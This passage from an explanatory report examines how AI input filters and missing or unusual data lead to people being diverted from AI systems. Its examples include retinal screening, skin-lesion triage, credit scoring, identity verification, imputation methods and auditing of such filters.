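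An older patient with a cataract doesn't necessarily have retinopathy, the disease the AI looks for, so an age gap doesn't show that the filter diverts people at higher risk of it. A referral for an unreadable photograph may still lead to a cataract operation, a benefit that a study of retinopathy alone wouldn't measure.

Sometimes the disease that the AI is looking for makes the image unreadable. *Retinograd-AI* (Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a quality filter for patients with inherited retinal diseases at a London eye hospital. The filter is meant to keep poor images from an AI system that predicts which gene is responsible. The images record the faint glow that the retina gives off under blue light. The researchers ran the filter on 136,631 images and compared the share it rated gradable in different groups. These percentages don't apply to diabetic screening, because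 the type of image is different and the patients are much younger than most people with diabetic retinopathy.

| Group | Share of images rated gradable |
|---|---|
| Aged under 15 | 39.0% |
| Aged 15 to 30 | 66.2% |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 82.5% |
| Aged over 70 | 79.2% |
| White patients | 80.2% |
| Black patients | 74.5% |
| Asian patients | 67.7% |
| Patients with a faulty *PRPH2* gene | 93.1% |
| Patients with a faulty *RDH12* gene | 27.1% |

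The largest difference is between genes. Faults in *RDH12* cause disease early in life and damage the central part of the retina, which can erase the landmarks needed to read an image. Other genes on the list cause involuntary eye movements or discomfort in bright light, which make it hard to take a good photograph. A completeness check for retinal images would therefore divert most of the people with certain diagnoses, and a missing image would itself be evidence about the diagnosis.

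The gap between Asian and white patients is 12 points, and the margins of error don't overlap. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for age or gene, and families of different origins can carry different genes. The figure for Black patients is based on 89 people, and its margin of error of about seven points either way includes the figure for white patients, so the gap between those two groups could be due to chance. The filter is also only a model of human judgement. The experts who labelled images for it agreed with one another substantially but not closely, and the filter matched their labels on 91% of a test set of 133 images.

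The gene-guessing system had the right gene among its top five guesses for 68.9% of the images the filter accepted and 33.8% of those it rejected, so the filter does find images that the system handles badly. The paper's abstract presents this as an improvement from 33.8% to 68.9%, but the lower figure covers only the rejected images. If about 80% of images are gradable, accuracy on all of them would be about 62%, and filtering would add about 7 points. Naik and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering can inflate reported accuracy and remove a disproportionate share of some ages, sexes, ethnic groups and genotypes.

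Researchers can apply the same filter when they recruit patients. Skevas and colleagues admitted only people whose eyes were clear enough for a sharp photograph. Their system caught every case of referable diabetic retinopathy in 231 patients, but this is little evidence of how well it works for people with cataracts, whom it would have to turn away or guess about.

### When the AI accepts what people reject

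A filter can also be too lenient. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested an AI system at a community health centre in Punjab, India, where an optometrist photographed 686 eyes of 343 people. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The AI rejected only 4 of the 50 and none of the 21 with cataracts.

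The filter accepted 99.5% of the eyes, which looks excellent by the measure that most services report, and almost nobody had to make an extra journey because of a bad photograph. But the AI also gave results for 46 eyes that a trained person would have declined to judge. Duggal and colleagues think cataracts may have caused false alarms, because the share of healthy eyes that the AI correctly cleared fell from 96% in an earlier test to 65% in the health centre. The developer had also retrained the system between the two tests, so cataracts may not be the only cause of the drop. If the AI clears a clouded eye, the patient may go home reassured about a retina that nobody could see properly.

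Unlike the service in Punjab, the one in Tamil Nadu rejected far more photographs than its experts did and referred those patients elsewhere. Patients spend time and money on the referral, but they don't get a false answer. Someone comparing the two systems by coverage would prefer the one in Punjab.

Duggal and colleagues also found that many bad photographs were avoidable. At one stage, poor lighting control and power failures made 26% of images ungradable. After the team set up dark rooms, adjusted the equipment and made other changes, the figure fell to about 4%.

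### What happened to the patients afterwards

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google Health drew attention to these problems with a 2020 study of a retinopathy system in use at clinics in Thailand. According to a summary by Skevas and colleagues, lighting, the AI's threshold settings and the expense to patients all affected how the system worked. A strict threshold costs the developer nothing, but a patient whose photograph fails may lose a day's work travelling to a hospital to learn that her eyes are fine.

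Many people who are referred never go. In Punjab, 64 patients had a referral to an eye doctor. A month later, researchers reached 28 of them by phone, and only 9 of the 64 had gone, five of them to places with no eye-care service. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Others lacked family support, time or money of their own. At an American clinic in Tran and colleagues' review, 51 of 92 patients (55%) attended within a year of an AI referral, compared with 19% before the clinic had the AI.

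These patients were referred for any reason, while those in Punjab were referred for suspected disease. Attendance after an ungradable photograph could be lower, since an unreadable image is less alarming than a sign of disease. If the 947 people with rejected photographs in the Tamil Nadu sample attended at the Punjab rate, about 130 would see an eye doctor, compared with about 520 at the American rate. Brant and colleagues compared the AI with experts reading the same photographs, so they could count referrals but not visits, and they couldn't show how many people with unreadable photographs had retinopathy.

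For skin lesions, diverted patients are less likely to be lost to follow-up because they usually don't have to travel again. The dermatologist reviews photographs from the first visit. But this review can miss cancers. In their reply, Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that teledermatology catches 94.9% of skin cancers. If that held for the diverted lesions in Birmingham and West Suffolk, and those lesions included about 640 cancers, the reviewers would have missed about 30. They might have missed more, because they, like the AI, have no complete dermoscopic image of a lesion too large for the lens.

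Nobody has published how often DERM would be wrong about the ineligible lesions, so it is unclear whether excluding them is better or worse than letting DERM assess them. The evaluation reports four patients in Birmingham, from before July 2021, who came back with the same lesion and turned out to have cancer. At each visit, either DERM had referred the lesion to a hospital dermatologist or the lesion was ineligible, so the hospital's reviewers must have made the decision that ended the first visit. Two of the four lesions were ineligible at that first visit. Four patients are too few to calculate a rate, and the search would have missed anyone who went to another hospital.

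The diverted patients could also have gained from shorter queues. After the company's dermatologists had overturned some of DERM's proposed discharges, about 2,000 of the 14,500 cases (14%) still did not reach the hospital's reviewers. If the hospitals kept the same staff, the remaining cases should have had a faster or more careful review. The evaluation can't confirm this, because the hospitals had no reliable figures from before DERM for biopsies, discharges or most kinds of skin cancer. Thomas and colleagues list time to diagnosis, time to treatment and survival among the things that monitoring should eventually cover.

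## Thin files in credit scoring and failed matches in identity checks

When DERM can't use a photograph, a dermatologist still looks at the lesion. Lenders and government websites also put input filters in front of their software, but people who are filtered out may get a refusal letter or reach a web page that goes no further. A credit score requires a history of borrowing, and an online identity check requires a face, a document and records in several databases to match.

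Suppose Ruth has moved to Chicago. She pays for everything with a debit card and shares a roommate's phone plan. She wants a mortgage and online access to her tax records.

### Credit files too short to score

A credit score predicts whether someone will default, which usually means falling three months behind on a loan within two years. Scoring companies calculate the score from a credit report, the list of a person's loans, cards, balances and missed payments that a credit bureau keeps. If the report contains too little information, the scoring model returns no score. Each company sets its own minimum for this completeness check.

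*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) estimates how many Americans fail one such check because they are "credit invisible", meaning they have no credit record at all. The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator.

| Share of US adults | 2010, as published in 2015 | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
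| Have a record with no recent activity | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Have a record with too little payment history | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Have no record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In December 2020, about 32 million of 258 million US adults had no credit score, and 7 million of those had no credit record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also corrected its widely cited 2010 figure for people with no record, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. The old data left out reports that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau had counted those people as having no record. Most of them now count as having a record but no score, so the 2010 share without a score barely changed (19% before, 18% after). The correction therefore makes little difference to a lender, who gets no score either way. It matters more to anyone trying to help, because a person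 whose only entry is an unpaid debt has a different problem from a person with no entries.

Kambara leaves the breakdown by race, income and location to later work. The figures also cover all adults, so the share of loan applications that the check stops could be quite different.

Some lenders may refuse Ruth's application, while others may pass it to a loan officer for manual underwriting, which means judging it by hand from evidence such as her income, debts and deposit. Or she may end up with a different product, such as a payday loan, which is small, expensive and due on her next wage day. Payday lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus, so repaying the loan on time might add nothing to her file.

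In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of such systems in the UK, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that applicants in manual review wait longer and depend more on which officer they get, though the paper doesn't measure either effect. They also point out that the officer can't predict the future any better than the model can. A dermatologist who is unsure about a photograph can order a biopsy, but no test can show today whether Ruth will still have a job in two years. Neither they nor Kambara measured how many people without a score get a loan through manual underwriting, or how many of those borrowers repay it.

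Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, removed one filter, the minimum credit score, from their automated underwriting systems on December 1, 2025, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie, Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring*. The group, which campaigns against the government's policy on credit scores, quotes a critic who says the change makes it more important for the software to judge risk accurately.

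### Scores that pass the check but predict less

If Ruth had opened a credit card a few years ago, she might have a score, but probably an unreliable one. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among US mortgage applicants, using a panel of 50 million people's credit reports from 2009 to 2017. Its AUROC was 85% for people with 10 to 14 accounts on file and 72% for people with one or two. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

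Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 items in each credit report, but the gap stayed almost the same when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the smaller group more weight. About half of the gap (46–53%) arose because disadvantaged applicants more often had few accounts, past defaults or only one type of loan. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, whose first default was harder to predict.

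An imprecise score can cost people loans even if it isn't biased against them. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines the score with what it knows about applicants in general. With the score as the only evidence,

estimate = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀).

Here s is the creditworthiness that the score indicates, and μ is the average creditworthiness of applicants of that kind. h is the score's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and h₀ measures how tightly their creditworthiness clusters around that average.

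Suppose that μ is 0, h₀ is 1, and the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 0.6. Two applicants both have s = 1. For one, the score's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so h is 4, the estimate is 0.8 and the lender approves the loan. For the other, the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large, the ratio that Blattner and Nelson estimated between minority and other applicants, so the estimate is 0.45 and the lender refuses. The pull toward the average also raises the estimate of someone with s = −1, from −0.8 to −0.45, but the lender still refuses.

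About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with over 50% of others. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores for both groups would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points and close about half the gap. Nearly half of the additional approvals would go to people the lender would have approved if it had known their true risk. The benefit for low-income applicants would be smaller.

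The researchers also estimated what would happen if lenders had only the credit score, without information such as debts relative to income or the borrower's stake in the home. Wrong refusals would rise more for disadvantaged applicants than for others. A loan officer with time to look at such evidence might therefore help people with thin files, but this estimate comes from a model, not a test of loan officers. The data are also imperfect because the researchers counted people as refused if they applied and had no new mortgage within nine months, which includes anyone who changed their mind, and inferred minority status from names and addresses.

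### How an online identity check works

Ruth's tax records raise a different problem, because the agency must first establish that she is Ruth. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, does this:

1. Ruth photographs both sides of her driving licence. Software compares the image with the template for that licence, looks for tampering, and checks that the printed details match the barcode.
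2. The data company LexisNexis checks that her name, birth date and Social Security number all belong to one person.
3. Another service compares the licence details with the issuing state's records.
4. LexisNexis checks whether the phone number is hers and whether she is the account holder. Login.gov then sends a code to the phone.

Federal guidelines for sensitive accounts add a face match, in which software compares the applicant's selfie with the photograph on the document. Login.gov lacked this step in 2024, but GAO has since reported that the service offers remote checks that meet the guidelines.

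Ruth could fail the phone check because the contract is in her flatmate's name. Small failure rates also add up over several steps. If 95% of honest applicants passed each of five checks, and failures were independent, only about 77% would pass all five.

### Who fails the face and document checks

In 2022 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, declined to use face matching after finding that major commercial systems wrongly rejected Black people disproportionately often, according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*. The agency also cited tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which many but not all face-matching algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

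GSA then commissioned a larger test, in which 3,991 people photographed their faces and identity cards with their own phones, once for each of five commercial systems (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). The researchers reviewed the submissions by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so a rejection was the system's mistake. The table uses the study's code names for the systems.

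| System | Genuine people rejected | Range the study treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with darker skin (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

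The third column shows how far a group's rate could differ from the average before the study called the system inequitable. The ranges are wide enough that Marmot could have rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another and still counted as equitable. Fatima and colleagues add that three other systems came close to the upper limit for people with darker skin, a group of only 576. The true rejection rates may also be higher, because the study left out everyone who gave up partway through.

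Face matching alone can be far more accurate than these results suggest. In a later Department of Homeland Security test of 16 systems, one company's software rejected fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine matches, but three systems rejected more than half, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some had trouble finding and cropping the photograph on the card, and for a couple of them the failure rate varied by demographic group.

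That test took place at a dedicated facility, while GSA's covered the whole process in people's homes. The difference suggests that many honest people fail because of the camera, the lighting or the document check. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier Homeland Security test, the results of document checks depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that when the department tested seven document checkers in 2025, only one met the goal for limiting wrongful rejections of real cards, and a different one met the goal for catching fakes.

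GSA's study didn't separate the causes. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that the study's results were preliminary and that the final report would analyse each step.

### The post office, the video call and the tax office

If Login.gov can't accept the picture of Ruth's licence, she can take the card to a post office, where a clerk compares it with her face. In a 2024 trial that offered everyone this choice at the start, 57% of the people who proved their identity in person had chosen to do so then. But Ruth would first have to type in her details, and according to GAO, Login.gov checks them against databases before it issues the barcode that the clerk needs. The post office therefore helps people with a bad photograph more than people with a mismatched record, and it probably wouldn't solve the problem with her phone.

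The IRS instead uses a private company, ID.me. People can submit a selfie and a photo of their ID, or join a video call with a live agent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025). The contract also covers in-person kiosks. About 70% of attempts succeed, but GAO's James McTigue said the IRS had set no goals for judging whether that rate was good, as Biometric Update's *Auditor demands better accounting from IRS for biometric identity proofing* reports. The other 30% could be impostors, people who gave up or honest people the system rejected. ID.me says the pass rate was 40% under the previous system, which relied on algorithms alone, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight*.

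Some people never reach the identity check. The Small Business Administration told GAO that 30–40% of its users failed while creating a Login.gov account, which requires only an email address, a password and a security code.

In-person checks can also have queues. In 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that unexpectedly large numbers of visitors had caused safety and security problems at some tax offices. It recommended that the IRS plan ahead using data on how many people receive the letter telling them to prove their identity in person, where they live and whether appointments are available.

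The 2025 revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* requires identity services to have a procedure for people who can't complete the normal check, but lets each service choose its own. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) found that the IRS had no measurable goals for its identity programme and no documented procedure for routinely evaluating its provider. Neither GAO report gives figures for how many honest people fail online and then succeed by another route, how long that takes them, or how many give up.

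### Outcomes that a refusal hides

Joan's surgery can find out later whether she had a heart attack, even if she never got a score, but the lender can't find out whether Ruth would have repaid a loan she never received. The clinics in the missing-data example could learn about their untested patients by tracing 100 of them, but tracing 100 refused applicants wouldn't show how many would have repaid. Missing-data theory shows that the accepted cases can't fill this gap in the lender's data.

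Blattner and Nelson got around part of this problem by checking whether refused mortgage applicants fell behind on other loans, such as car loans and credit cards. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one such loan, but people with empty credit files have none, so the method doesn't work for them.

They also used the timing of US bank examinations. Regulators regularly examine how well banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks approve more loans there just before an examination. The extra loans show how often borrowers near the cut-off default. Among them, about 6.9% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of others, so lenders didn't seem to be holding minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk. This gives little information about people far below the cut-off, whom banks refuse even before an examination.

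A person going through an identity check either is or isn't who they claim to be, but the agency may never learn which. An impostor who stops after a failed selfie can look the same in the agency's data as an honest person who stops out of frustration. GSA's study avoided this problem by recruiting people and confirming that they were genuine. An agency could test its own service the same way, including the fallback.

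Refusal also affects the next application. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who can't get credit now will have less on their credit reports when another lender looks. Joan can complete her record by having the blood test her surgery wants, but Ruth needs a lender to accept her before she can build the history that most lenders require.

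## Ways to handle incomplete and unusual records

Designers' choices, starting with what data the system requires, partly determine whether a gap like Joan's or Ruth's keeps someone from the AI.

### Using data that most people have

American doctors often estimate heart risk with the PREVENT equations, which need cholesterol results. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 52% of patients at Duke University's health system had no such results on file. Harris and colleagues therefore built a model that does not use cholesterol, long-term blood sugar or kidney function. People who use cocaine or methamphetamine often get fragmented care, and a model that required laboratory results would have learned only from those who had been tested.

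The simplest version uses age, smoking, systolic blood pressure, heart medication, whether the patient is Black, and whether cocaine is the only one of the two drugs they use. Its AUROC for predicting heart disease, stroke or heart failure within three years was 73% in 6,940 patients. It is unclear how much the simplification reduced accuracy, because the researchers didn't fit a version with the laboratory values for comparison.

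The model still needs a blood pressure reading, and the study dropped 761 people who had none. Harris and colleagues considered estimating the missing readings from the other data but judged the estimates too imprecise, because they could have been wrong by about 37 mmHg in either direction. But their formula suggests the effect on the score would be modest. It adds 0.006 to the log-odds of an event for each mmHg, so an error of 37 mmHg would move a true score of 30% to about 26% or 35%. A doctor would probably find that score, shown with a warning, more useful than no score. In a clinic, though, a nurse can take the reading.

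Missing outcomes may be a bigger problem. The study kept everyone who had an event, but kept people without one only if they returned to the health system after three years. That raises the apparent risk, as in the hypothetical hospital that always completed the records of heart attack patients. The 29.6% event rate and the model's predictions are therefore probably too high for the whole population.

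### Filling in the blank

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, but the method used to build a model may not work in a clinic. According to *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the developers of QRISK3 used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and they used patients' outcomes to help choose those values. A new patient's outcome isn't known yet, so the QRISK3 calculator fills blanks with simple averages instead. A test on data filled by multiple imputation might not show how well the model works when blanks are filled with averages.

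Digitale and colleagues' study of children on ventilators compared several methods of filling in missing values using only what a hospital knows at the time. The table shows how much each method reduced the error in the filled-in values, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1.

| What fills the gap | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| The patient's own last measurement | 0.41 |
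| A value from a similar patient, found with decision trees (random forest) | 0.33 |
| A regression on the most useful other measurements (LASSO) | 0.26 |
| A value from a patient with a similar predicted value | 0.22 |
| The average of the training data | 0 |

More accurate guesses at missing values didn't always lead to better predictions. Carrying the last measurement forward gave predictions only 1.3% better, on average, than the other methods. Filling gaps with the average was the least accurate way to guess the missing values, but it led to predictions nearly as good as the best method's when the prediction model was gradient boosting. The model may have learned to use the repeated average as a sign that nobody had taken a measurement.

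Carrying values forward worked best for measurements that change slowly, but it can't help a patient who has no earlier value. Digitale and colleagues found that the standard software for multiple imputation refits its model for each new patient, which is too slow for use at the bedside.

Two methods with almost the same overall accuracy can treat groups of patients very differently. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) used 67 laboratory tests from 36,296 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III to predict death within the following week. Multiple imputation gave an AUROC of 74.2%, compared with 73.8% when the imputation also used the patient's ethnicity, sex or type of insurance. Statisticians often recommend adding these attributes because they make the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption more plausible.

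The researchers then supposed that the hospital could give extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Adding group information halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap between Black patients and others in the share of high-risk patients the system missed. However, the same method produced the smallest gap between men and women. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

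In simulations, the best method depended on why data were missing. Using group information helped a small group when its members had poorer access to tests, but hurt it when the gaps arose because doctors followed testing guidelines designed for the majority. A clinic that chooses a method by its overall AUROC could therefore disadvantage some of its patients without noticing.

### Learning from the gap

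A model can also treat the absence of a value as information. The simplest way is a missing-value indicator, M, which is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. For Joan's surgery, a model might calculate

score = a + b × cholesterol + c × age + d × M,

with a fixed number in place of any missing cholesterol value. The weight d then captures how the risk of people without a test differs from that of the others.

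Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, go further by fitting a separate model, called a pattern submodel, for each combination of missing values. Joan would get a score from a model trained only on people without a cholesterol result, using the other information in their records. This estimates P(Y | Z, R = 0), the risk for people whose result is missing, which can't be estimated from complete records.

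If the records contained only the test, the submodel for untested patients would correctly give them a risk of about 3% in clinic A and 12% in clinic B. A model trained on everyone without the test variable would give all patients a risk of 10% in clinic A and 15% in clinic B, because leaving out a variable also discards the information about whether it was recorded.

Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume show that the submodels are the best choice within a given type of model, because the expected error is a weighted sum over the patterns:

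expected error = sum over patterns m of P(m) × (expected error among people with pattern m).

Each submodel affects only its own term, so minimizing each term minimizes the total. This argument doesn't apply to the AUROC, which compares people with different patterns.

Researchers compared submodels, one for each pattern of missing measurements, with multiple imputation on data from 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients. Both methods used ten measurements to predict a score for how sick each patient was. Only 42% of the patients had all ten measurements, and 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns of missing measurements occurred. On the original data, submodels did no better than multiple imputation. The researchers then added 25 points to the score of every patient without a blood oxygen measurement, so that its absence helped predict the score. On the altered data, the submodels' error was about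 half that of multiple imputation.

A model gains more from knowing which values are missing when the gaps are more informative. The gaps seem to have been informative in Jeanselme and colleagues' intensive care data, since adding indicators for missing values raised the AUROC from 73.8% to 78.6%.

Rare patterns of missing values are a problem for submodels. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume suggest fitting a submodel only if the pattern has at least twice as many patients as the model has variables. For rarer patterns, they train on all patients who have the values available in that pattern. Hong and colleagues point out that submodels cannot handle a pattern that never occurred in training.

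A hospital that buys a model may not have the training data. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* describes how to derive submodels from an existing model, with a correction based on the hospital's own patients. In simulations, the submodels performed about as well as imputation.

Indicators and submodels both go wrong if the reasons for the gaps differ, as they do between clinics A and B. The reasons can also change within one clinic once the model is in use. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 people, about half of whom lacked the one measurement the model used. The measurement was missing mostly in healthier people, and its absence depended partly on something a doctor might notice but not record. Groenwold trained a model with an indicator on these data, then changed who was measured.

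| Who gets the measurement when the model is in use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same kinds of people as in training | 69.9% |
| Everyone | 66.3% |
| A random half | 54.1% |
| Nobody | 50.0% |

When everyone was measured, the predictions were about 10 percentage points too high on average, because the model had learned that people with a measurement tend to be sicker. Multiple imputation looked more robust, with an AUROC of 66.3% when a random half were measured, but it used people's outcomes to fill the gaps, which a clinic can't do.

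Groenwold is concerned that a doctor who learns that a test matters to the model may start ordering it for more people. He thinks this is less likely when software calculates the score in the background than when doctors fill in a chart. Joan's surgery would change its habits in the same way if it began following up every missing cholesterol result, so a model that had learned from which results were missing would then need retraining.

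### Asking for the missing value

Some AI systems can ask for missing information, but they have to judge when another answer would help. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three language models on 50 invented patients. Each model saw a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the evidence for each patient, which made 200 situations. It could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. The models weren't told how much evidence remained hidden.

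At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% when it had all of it. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. How many patients face another question or a referral could therefore depend heavily on which model a clinic buys.

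Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In the 105 situations where it asked a question and there was information left to reveal, they compared its question with one picked at random from the same patient's record. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% of the time after a random one. Those diagnoses were right 65% of the time after its own question and 67% after a random one. Qwen's own questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but they didn't clearly make it more accurate.

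The published percentages also allow a comparison between this version of Qwen and one that could only answer or abstain.

| Outcome in 200 situations | Answer or abstain | Answer, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Letting Qwen ask questions removed 27 right diagnoses and only two wrong ones. In 25 of the 92 situations without a diagnosis, Qwen had asked for more when there was nothing left to ask. This version of Qwen was fairly small, and larger models might choose better. The questions came from a fixed list, so the test doesn't cover open conversation with a patient.

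Asking for a missing value is easy if the patient is in the room and knows the answer, but Joan would need a blood test and a morning off work to supply hers. Asking also can't help someone whose record is complete but unusual.

### Setting a threshold for each group

An out-of-distribution detector may flag members of a small group too often. One remedy is to give that group its own threshold, but the detector then usually misses more of the cases it is meant to catch.

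Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for ordinary patients in the majority, 1 for ordinary patients in a small group, and 2.5 for patients in either group who are truly unlike the training data. A threshold of 1.64 diverts 5% of the ordinary majority patients and 26% of the ordinary patients in the small group. Raising the small group's threshold to 2.64 reduces the share of its ordinary patients who are diverted to 5%, but also reduces the share of its unusual patients the detector catches from 80% to 44%.

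If the group has 1,000 members and 20 of them are truly unusual, the separate threshold lets about 205 more ordinary people through to the AI, along with seven more unusual ones. This is worthwhile if the AI is usually right about the 205 and a mistake on the other seven isn't very dangerous. The loss in detection can also be smaller than this. Shekhar and colleagues trained a detector to flag groups equally often, and it found outliers about as well as an ordinary detector.

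A clinic also needs to know whether the 5% will hold for future patients. Szabó, Weltsch and Ádámné-Major (2026), in *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, certify the false alarms of detectors for cameras and laser scanners in self-driving cars with a formula that works for any detector:

true rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

N is the number of ordinary test cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong, such as 5%. The formula assumes the test cases are a random sample of the ordinary cases the detector will receive. With the 16,200 test images in the study, the margin was just under one percentage point.

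The margin can be much wider for groups of people. It is 5.5 points for a group with 500 test cases and 12 points for a group with 100, so a measured rate of 5% in the smaller group guarantees only that the true rate is below about 17%. To make the guarantee hold for several groups at once, the designer divides δ by the number of groups, which widens each margin. With five groups, the margin for 500 test cases rises to 6.8 points. The groups that filters turn away most often are frequently small, so they tend to get the weakest guarantees.

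Szabó and colleagues certify only false alarms, reasoning that other safety systems in the car handle missed cases. A clinic may have no such backup, and it can't easily certify misses because it would need a sample of the unusual cases that will arrive in future.

### Auditing a filter

A clinic can measure most of what it needs to know about a filter by keeping records and checking samples. Each step of an audit supplies a number needed to determine whether the filter lowers total error.

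| Step | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Log every case, with the filter's decision and the reason | Coverage |
| Compare diversion rates between groups | The share of each group diverted |
| Follow diverted people to their outcome | The fallback's error rate on diverted cases |
| Run the AI silently on a random sample of diverted cases | The AI's error rate on diverted cases |

The log should record which value is missing and why, so that readers can distinguish a clotted sample from a patient who was too ill to travel. It should also include people who gave up before the check finished, whom the federal study of identity checks left out.

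When comparing groups, the clinic should count people of unknown ethnicity as a separate group, since they often have the least complete records. It should also compare the reasons for diversion. If older people fail an eye check because of cataracts, a referral for surgery might help them more than a better camera operator would.

Following people to their outcome is the most expensive step. Suppose the clinic picks 200 diverted people at random, traces 170 of them, and finds that the fallback was wrong about 16 of those, or 9%. The error rate for the whole sample is 8% if the fallback was right about all 30 untraced people, and 23% if it was wrong about all of them. The untraced people may be the ones who never reached the next appointment, so the clinic shouldn't assume that they resemble the rest.

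In the silent run, clinicians must not see the AI's answer, because it could change their decisions and distort the fallback's error rate. If a record has missing values, the clinic has to choose a method for filling them in before it runs the AI, so it measures the combined error of the AI and that method. It then judges both the AI and the fallback against the same outcomes. Naik and colleagues similarly ran their gene-prediction system on the retinal images that their filter had rejected.

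A small audit can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, about a third of the diverted cases came from Group B, so a random sample of 200 diverted cases would include about 65 people from that group. If the AI is wrong about 12% of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Sampling 200 people from each group would reduce it to about 4.5 points. Reliably distinguishing an AI error rate of 12% from a fallback error rate of 8% would take around 900 cases for each, or fewer if both judge the same people and tend to make the same mistakes, so most clinics would need to pool their results with others.

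The audit should also have a person check the AI's answers on a random sample of accepted cases. These checks give an estimate of the AI's error rate on accepted cases and may reveal unusual cases that the filter let through. They can also improve the detector. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors reviewing 5% of incoming images from four collections of skin and tissue images. Their software adjusted the detector's score for each new image according to how similar the image was to the reviewed ones.

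Reviewing images close to the threshold raised the average AUROC from 75.5% to 81.9%. Reviewing random images and using the answers in the same way raised it to 81.4%. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of the error rate, which a sample of borderline cases does not. The answers in these tests came from the existing labels, so they were more consistent than real doctors' opinions would be.

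A clinic that wants to compare the filter with its old way of working has to measure the old error rates and waiting times before switching the filter on. The hospitals that introduced DERM had no reliable earlier figures for most of the outcomes that mattered.

### What reporting standards ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether with traditional statistics or machine learning. It replaced a 2015 version. Under the checklist, researchers should explain how a clinic should handle poor or missing inputs, whether users have to deal with the input data themselves, and how much expertise that takes.

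Many studies don't report how they handled missing data or what users would have to do. *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* found that only one of 30 studies described what users would have to do, and half gave no results for key groups of patients. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* found that 26 of 50 studies didn't report whether any data were missing or how the researchers handled them, and none met all the criteria on using the model in current care. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies, the checklist items on poor data and user interaction were reported 23% of the time on average. Some of the studies in these reviews may be older than the checklist, so the figures don't necessarily show that researchers are ignoring it.

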